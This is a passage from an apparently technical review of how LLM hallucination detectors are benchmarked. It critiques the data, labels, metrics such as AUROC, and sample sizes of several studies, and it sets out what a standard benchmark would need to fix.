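Six models wrote RAGTruth's answers, but none of them is among the 12 that *PARALLAX* tested. *PARALLAX* reports a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods, which leaves out PRISM at 0.39 and activation variance at 0.78. The activation variance score could be inflated if answers to the same prompt fell on both sides of the split, since a prompt that causes one model to hallucinate may well do the same to others.

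A near-total failure on RAGTruth is also surprising because knowing only which model wrote each answer would give an AUROC of 0.73 on the question-answering part and 0.78 on the summaries, based on counts from Niu and colleagues. Probes that exploit surface cues elsewhere should have picked up some of this signal. Perhaps 400 training answers were too few to learn to recognise six models, or the sample was less varied. A mismatch between answers and labels would also produce scores near 0.5.

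SAPLMA did much better in *OpenHalDet*, where models wrote their own answers to RAGTruth's prompts. A detector can also be tested on a model's own answers with the additional test set described in *LUMINA* (2025), which contains labelled answers that Llama-3-8B wrote to RAGTruth prompts.

#### Transfer between datasets

*PARALLAX* also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on all six:

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
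|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

The best transfer result, 0.725, came from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute it to the two sets being of the same kind, but their own classification puts them in different groups. Overlap is a better explanation, since most of HaluBench comes from HaluEval and some answers may have appeared in both training and testing.

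Probes trained on MedHallu, the legal set and RAGTruth scored 0.31 to 0.35 on HaluBench. Scores that far below 0.5 suggest the probes learned a feature, possibly length or style, that is associated with hallucinations in one dataset and with correct answers in the other. Apart from the HaluBench column, the transfer scores average 0.51. Poor transfer agrees with Stacey and colleagues' findings, but this table adds little support because most of these probes also did badly on the dataset they were trained on.

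The study's warning about HaluEval and MedHallu therefore holds, though Namjoo and colleagues provide better support for it than the study's own control does. SAPLMA's 0.75 on TruthfulQA is also credible as a score for reading ready-made pairs, but it is only slightly above the 0.715 possible with six features of the wording. The study's broader conclusions, that supervised probes work on freely generated answers and label-free detectors don't, lack support because almost none of the tests used answers from the model under study.

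## What would a standard benchmark have to fix?

A standard benchmark should hold enough of the test constant that a difference between two scores comes from the detectors themselves. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) list seven properties that a benchmark's test data should have, including errors that models made in ordinary use, labels that people have verified, long source documents and answers from several models. None of the 23 benchmarks they examined has all seven, so they built TRIVIA+, which does. Their list covers only the data. Published scores also differ because researchers train, tune, reimplement and score the same detector in different ways, so a standard benchmark has to specify those steps too.

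### The error and its unit

A standard benchmark first has to define hallucination. Kim and colleagues tabulate the definitions in earlier papers, some of which count any factual error while others count only confident ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that running detectors in a shared framework makes their scores comparable but not necessarily valid, because validity depends on how the answers were judged to be hallucinations or not. The simplest fix is to give each answer two labels when a source is available, one for whether the answer is true and one for whether the source supports it, and to score detectors on each label separately.

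A standard benchmark would have to fix the unit of scoring as well as the definition of hallucination. Belikova and Rykov scored the same prediction against labels for characters, words, entities and sentences, using the usual measure for each, and the results ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. The benchmark would also need a fixed rule for combining the scores of small units into a score for the whole answer.

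Counting an answer as flagged if any of its sentences is flagged can decide the result on long answers. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences will flag about 40% of ten-sentence answers that contain no errors. In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) tested two detectors that use this rule, and both flagged nearly all the hallucinated summaries along with many faithful ones. Emery and colleagues attribute this to the loss of context between sentences, but the any-sentence rule could produce the same pattern on its own.

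### Answers, labels and refusals

Each model should generate its own answers, because ready-made ones reveal little about how uncertain it would have been. All detectors should then score the same saved answers and use the same saved samples, as they do in *OpenHalDet*. Hidden states are harder to share because of their size. In Llama-3.1-8B, they take up about 0.26 megabytes per token, or about 260 gigabytes for 10,000 answers of 100 tokens. But anyone with the same version of the model can recompute them from the saved tokens, so the benchmark only has to record the tokens, the prompt, the sampling settings and the exact model.

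An LLM judge can supply the correctness labels if people check a random sample of its verdicts for each dataset and model. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, did a check of this kind on claims from biographies in four languages. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's on 98% of the English claims and 89% of the Russian ones, and about 16% of the claims were false in both languages. If the judge's mistakes were random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score about 0.82 in English and 0.70 in Russian. A reader without those agreement rates might conclude that the detector can't handle Russian. (The published $F_1$ scores for Russian and Chinese are higher than the other figures allow, so even this check contains an error.)

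The model that labels the answers should not also power a detector in the ranking. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues had a commercial language model label the answers in TRIVIA+ and compared its labels with human ones. An LLM judge given three worked examples had an $F_1$ of 0.93 against the model's labels but 0.69 against the human labels. The gap was much smaller for a fine-tuned classifier, which scored 0.71 against the model's labels and 0.66 against the human ones. Even after two rounds of training, individual human annotators were correct only about 77% of the time, so each answer received up to six votes.

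A standard benchmark needs one rule for handling refusals. The most useful rule would exclude them from the main score, report their number for each model and dataset, and count "nobody knows" as correct when that is the accepted answer. The counts would also show when excluding refusals leaves too few answers, as seems to have happened with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA in *OpenHalDet*.

### Rules for the detectors

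Many detectors called unsupervised use truth labels somewhere, if only to choose a layer or the sign of the score. A benchmark could give every detector the same labelled development set and record how much of it the developers used. It could then rank separately the detectors that use no truth labels, those that use at most 100 for any purpose, and those that use any number. Developers in the first group would have to declare in advance whether a high score means a hallucination, and the benchmark would report an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.3 rather than flip it to 0.7. Each ranking should also show what access to the model each detector needs, so that users of a commercial model can find the best black-box detector.

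Every results table should include simple controls, such as answer length, a classifier given only the answer, and a classifier given only the question. If a new detector barely beats them, the test set's labels can probably be predicted from superficial features. The table should also include the model's probability for its whole answer (MSP), because on short answers it beat many methods that are more complicated.

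A standard benchmark would need to give trained detectors two scores, one on new answers from the datasets they were trained on and one on datasets not used in their training. A single average can hide the difference between them. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines nine human-labelled test sets covering six tasks and measures how well detectors mark hallucinated words. A detector fine-tuned on RAGTruth had the best average $F_1$, 0.52, just ahead of GPT-5-mini with a simple prompt at 0.50. The fine-tuned detector scored 0.66 against GPT-5-mini's 0.54 on the three tasks that include RAGTruth's test data, but 0.37 against 0.45 on the other three.

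The same applies to language models. Deng and colleagues leave a whole model family out of training and test on it. They also split the data by question, so that all models' answers to the same question stay in the same split.

A reimplemented detector should reproduce the original result on the original data, to within sampling error, before it enters the ranking. This check would have caught the changes that may have lowered HaloScope's score by more than 10 points in later studies. A version that fails the check, or that trains on different labels from the original, should be given a different name.

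A standard benchmark should report the resources each detector uses alongside its accuracy. Li and colleagues report running time in seconds for a fixed number of answers, but that time depends on the hardware. Adding the number of extra tokens generated and the number of truth labels used would let readers estimate the resources needed on their own machines.

Public test items lose value as developers and models learn them. Emery and colleagues suspect that some of the detectors they tested had already been trained on well-known datasets such as SQuAD. Organisers could keep part of the test hidden and replace it regularly. Developers of white-box detectors would then have to submit code for the organisers to run, because they can't compute hidden states for questions they can't see.

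A standard benchmark should include current models, even those that outsiders can reach only through an application programming interface (API). What an API returns limits which detectors can run. *From Tokens to Semantics* requested the five most likely candidates for each token, but GPT-5.4 returned only one, which made it impossible to measure how the model's probability was spread over the alternatives. A benchmark should therefore record what each API provided on the day of the test.

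### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a user has to pick one. Suppose the scores of correct answers and of hallucinations follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of $A$ then determines the share of hallucinations caught, $t$, at any false-alarm rate $f$ (the share of correct answers flagged):

$$t = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\right),$$

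where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Precision also depends on the base rate of hallucinations, $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this gives:

| AUROC | Hallucinations caught | Precision at a 40% base rate | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 23% | 61% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 71% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 57% | 79% | 23% |
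| 0.95 | 85% | 85% | 31% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 misses almost two-thirds of the hallucinations. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, five out of six of the detector's alarms are false. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 raises more false alarms than true ones at that error rate.

Real scores are not exactly normally distributed, but the formula came close in the one case from the earlier sections where it can be checked. It predicts that, at this false-alarm rate, Obeso and colleagues' perplexity baseline would catch 39% of hallucinated details and their probe would catch 57%. They actually caught 36% and 59%.

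*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sorts the available measures into seven families. Three additions to AUROC could be enough for a benchmark of hallucination detectors, provided the benchmark also reports the base rate and results at a few fixed false-alarm rates.

#### Precision-recall area

The area under the precision-recall curve summarises a detector's precision as its threshold falls and it catches more hallucinations. Random guessing scores the base rate of hallucinations, rather than the 0.5 it scores on AUROC. The measure therefore exposes weak results that a respectable AUROC can conceal. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested five uncertainty scores on text in which 15% of the entities were hallucinated. The best had an AUROC of 0.78 and a precision-recall area of 0.40. At the threshold that maximised its $F_1$,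 only 38% of the entities it flagged were hallucinations. However, precision-recall areas can't be compared across datasets with different base rates, so this measure can't replace AUROC.

#### Rejection curves

A rejection curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as the user withholds more of the suspicious ones. With a 40% base rate, the detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would withhold 21% of answers at a 10% false-alarm rate, and accuracy would rise from 60% to 68%. With a 5% base rate, it would withhold 11%, and accuracy would rise from 95% to 96.5%. Whether that gain is worth losing a ninth of the answers depends on the application. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which Stacey and colleagues used, reduces the curve to one number. This makes detectors easy to rank but hides how much accuracy the user gains.

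#### Calibration

AUROC also ignores calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* reports the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of a correct answer and the actual share of correct answers. For GPT-4o, a score based on the similarity of sampled answers had an error of 0.04 on HotpotQA and 0.72 on a set of mathematics problems. A user who read that score as a probability would be badly misled on the mathematics problems.

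Vashurin and colleagues calibrate scores by fitting a non-decreasing curve that maps them to the quality of labelled answers. This keeps the answers in the same order and lets readers interpret the scores as expected quality. Fitting the curve requires truth labels, and the benchmark reserves up to 1,000 answers per dataset for this step. Calibrated semantic entropy is therefore no longer label-free, even if its AUROC hasn't changed.

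#### The labels behind a threshold

Setting a threshold takes labels too. To aim for a false-alarm rate of 10%, a user can score some answers known to be correct and put the threshold where 10% of the scores lie above it. The true rate would usually end up between about 5% and 16% with 100 such answers, and between 8% and 12% with 1,000. A benchmark should set thresholds on the development set and report results on the test set, because choosing the best threshold on the test set gives a result no user could obtain.

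The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. In *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for finding statements that a source doesn't support, three probes had AUROCs of 0.869, 0.879 and 0.880 on RAGTruth's question-answering part. Their $F_1$ scores were in the opposite order, at 0.606, 0.562 and 0.530.

Some detectors offer few thresholds to choose from. Five samples can form clusters in only seven combinations of sizes (all five together, four and one, and so on), so the discrete version of semantic entropy can take at most seven values. There may be no threshold that gives a false-alarm rate near the one the user wants. A benchmark should report the nearest rate the detector can reach.

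None of these measures separates confident errors from obvious ones. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) suggests calculating AUROC separately on the answers with the lowest or highest uncertainty. If each detector defined its own low-uncertainty group, the scores would cover different answers and would not be comparable. A benchmark could instead use one fixed group for all detectors, such as the questions on which all cached samples agree.

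### How many answers are enough?

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used approximation for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. With $n_1$ hallucinations and $n_0$ correct answers,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}.$$

For an AUROC of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.22 with 10 answers in each class, ±0.10 with 50, and ±0.03 with 500. The size of the rarer class limits how narrow the interval can get. With 50 hallucinations, raising the number of correct answers from 50 to 950 narrows the interval only from ±0.10 to ±0.08.

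Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on two compressed 3-billion-parameter models, using 200 TriviaQA questions for each model. Semantic entropy ranked last on the Llama model and first on the Qwen model, from which Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking inverts. But only 12 of the Llama answers and 5 of the Qwen answers counted as correct. The confidence intervals overlap on both models, and the four Qwen scores all lie between 0.86 and 0.89. Two random rankings of four detectors would disagree at least this much one time in six.

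The labels are also doubtful. An accuracy of 2.5% to 6% is very low for TriviaQA. The scoring rule compares the answer's words with the reference, so it may have rejected correct answers written as full sentences. Mittal and Mittal did notice that a different word-matching rule failed on TruthfulQA, where it passed about 60% of the answers even though they expected models of this size to get fewer than 30% right.

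When two detectors are tested on the same answers, their sampling errors are correlated, so the confidence interval for the difference between them can be narrower than their separate intervals suggest. If that correlation is 0.5, a benchmark needs nearly 600 hallucinations and as many correct answers to have an 80% chance of confirming a real gap of 4 points, about the size of SAPLMA's lead over self-evaluation on Qwen3-8B. If the model is wrong only 5% of the time, finding that many hallucinations takes almost 12,000 answers. The benchmark should compute the intervals by repeatedly resampling the answers and recalculating the difference, and it should also run the training of trained detectors several times.

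Counting small units can make a test set look larger than it is. Yeh and colleagues scored 18,785 entities from only 157 biographies. If a detector does badly on a little-known person, it probably does badly on dozens of entities at once. Resampling should therefore draw whole biographies rather than individual entities.

### Four benchmarks against the specification

LM-Polygraph, by Vashurin and colleagues, has the measures closest to those a standard benchmark would need. It covers nearly 30 methods, has models write their own answers for seven datasets, and scores individual claims in biographies. It includes GPT-4o-mini, which it treats as a text-only model. For whole answers, it uses PRR with a graded measure of quality, which avoids the usual cut-off between right and wrong.

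Its results by answer length show why one average is not enough. For answers of one or two characters, MSP had a PRR of 0.71, and a method that measures how far sampled answers entail one another had 0.64. For answers of more than 210 characters, MSP had only 0.26, while the entailment method had 0.63. The very short answers probably come mostly from multiple-choice questions, so the type of question probably changed along with the length. Even so, a ranking based on short answers would mislead someone who wants to check long ones.

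The benchmark's main weakness is how it grades question answering. Vashurin and colleagues use AlignScore to check whether the model's answer supports the reference, which avoids penalising answers written as full sentences. But the answer "1813, by Mary Shelley" also supports the reference "1813", so the check may miss the false author.

HalluMix has the widest mix of source-based tasks, with 6,500 examples, half faithful and half hallucinated. Emery and colleagues made many of the hallucinations by pairing a summary with an unrelated document or an answer with the wrong passage. They added ten irrelevant passages to the faithful examples only, because a passage added to a hallucinated example might accidentally support the hallucination. A program that only counts passages could therefore do well, and they don't report testing for this. Adding passages to both groups and checking that none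 supports a hallucination would remove this clue.

The seven detectors tested in HalluMix are language-model judges, fine-tuned models and commercial services. None uses the token probabilities or hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, or samples further answers from it, so the results don't measure how well the unsupervised methods described here perform. The most accurate detector, at 82.1%, is from Quotient AI, the company that built the benchmark. The next two have 80.8%. The top detector's precision of 76% depends on half the examples being hallucinated. It flags about 29% of faithful answers, so its precision would be 15% if only 5% of answers were hallucinated.

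HalluEntity, by Yeh and colleagues, has the smallest labeled unit, the entity. They took ChatGPT-written biographies whose individual facts were already labeled, used GPT-4o to transfer those labels to the entities in the text, and corrected the results by hand. Seventeen other models then processed the biographies, so the scores measure how unlikely ChatGPT's wording is under those models as well as their uncertainty about the facts.

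The benchmark also needs a text-only control. Its "entities" include words such as "he" and "on", which count as correct by rule, while nouns, names, adjectives and numbers are wrong much more often. Based on the published rates for each type of word, flagging those four types and nothing else would give an AUROC of about 0.63. Three of the five uncertainty scores reached only 0.57 with Llama-3-8B. The best one, at 0.78, gives every word outside a list of keywords a score of zero, so part of its lead may come from skipping words that can't be wrong. (The estimate of 0.63 is rough, because it counts words rather than entities.)

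*OpenHalDet* is strongest on shared answers, variety of tasks and measured cost. The table compares all four:

| Requirement | LM-Polygraph | HalluMix | HalluEntity | *OpenHalDet* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Answer; claim in biographies | Answer | Entity | Answer |
| Model's own answers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Labels | Comparison with references; GPT-4 for claims | Original labels, or how the example was made | Fact labels transferred by GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
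| Check by people | 97 to 275 claims per language | Mostly inherited from the source datasets | All entity labels | None reported |
| Rule for refusals | None stated | Not needed | Not needed | Left out |
| Separate rankings by label use | No | No | Not needed; no detector trains on labels | No |
| Length and text-only controls | Results by length only | Results by length only | Results by word type only | No |
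| Trained detectors tested on left-out datasets | No | Not controlled | Not needed | No |
| Measures | PRR, AUROC, precision-recall area, calibration | Accuracy, precision, recall, $F_1$ | AUROC, precision-recall area, best $F_1$ | AUROC |
| Cost | Rated low, medium or high | Not reported | Not reported | Measured in seconds |
| API-only models | GPT-4o-mini | No | As the writer only | No |

None of the four keeps a hidden test set or requires a reimplementation to match the original result first. LM-Polygraph's measures and claim checks would be fairly easy to add to *OpenHalDet*'s pipeline, but human labels and left-out datasets would take more work.

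Newer benchmarks improve the data more than the comparison of detectors. TRIVIA+ has human labels for answers from three models, with source documents of up to 94,000 characters. Two of the models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B, are open, so researchers could recompute their hidden states from the saved answers. The third is a commercial model that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues can't name for legal reasons. To find more hallucinations, they kept only questions where that model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, so the benchmark's 35% hallucination rate differs from the rate a user would see.

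*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) adds question answering and dialogue summaries in four languages, with separate labels for wrong entities, wrong relations and wrong sentences. SHAM-Bench, released in October 2026, is designed to grow as others contribute datasets. 38% of its answers come from a 2021 collection of summaries and translations by much older systems, although Huang and Lane describe the answers as the work of modern language models. They publish the test data and didn't test detectors that use hidden states or sampling.

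### One ranking or several?

A single ranking is easy to use and quote, but its winner depends on the mix of tasks. In HalluMix, one detector drops from third place to fifth when the summaries are left out. Separate rankings for every combination of label use, access level, task and definition would avoid this problem, but they would give each developer dozens of chances to rank first in at least one.

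A reasonable compromise is one main ranking for each level of label use, calculated on held-out datasets, with access level and cost listed beside each score. The organisers would have to choose the main metric before seeing any results. They should also publish the full table for users with a particular task in mind. For example, a bank that labels its own customers' questions would look at how detectors score on the kind of data they were trained on.

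#### Fixed answers or fresh models

If a benchmark uses a fixed set of model answers, people can label them carefully and use them to compare a detector from 2028 with one from 2024. But the set preserves the mistakes of old models. Collecting fresh answers from newer models keeps the test relevant, though it requires new labels each time.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) offers a way to reduce that work. Its FaithJudge method keeps the source articles fixed and collects human labels for several models' responses to them. To evaluate a new model's response to one of these articles, it gives an LLM judge the labelled responses to that article as examples. The method was built to compare language models, but its labels could also be used to score detectors. People would still have to check a sample of each new model's responses, because the model may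 make errors unlike any in the examples.

Questions generated by a program avoid the labelling problem. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, in which the right answer is known exactly. Generated questions are also easy to replace, which suits a hidden test. They can't be used to test how a detector handles popular misconceptions, though, because those come from what people have written.

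The best benchmark would probably combine fixed questions, new answers from current models each year, and one older open model in every round. If all the detectors scored lower on the new models but not on the old one, the new models' errors would be harder to detect. If a detector's score changed on the old model too, the cause would be in the software or the labels.

#### Factual and source-based errors together

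A benchmark can include both factual errors and claims the source doesn't support, but a single score can't represent both, because a true statement missing from the source is an error only of the second kind. A detector's average score across both kinds would mainly reflect how many examples of each the designers included.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues argue that checking whether a source supports an answer also covers factual errors if the source is accurate. That works for questions that come with a good source, but for open questions someone has to find one. Huang and Lane used GPT-5 to retrieve documents for their open questions, and a detector that relies on those documents may flag a true statement just because the search missed the evidence.

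The two labels proposed earlier would allow a direct test of whether a detector catches unsupported statements or factual errors, however its developers describe it. The benchmark's designers could include documents that contain a deliberate mistake. A detector of unsupported statements should then flag the true answer, because it contradicts the document, while a detector of factual errors should flag the answer that repeats the mistake.
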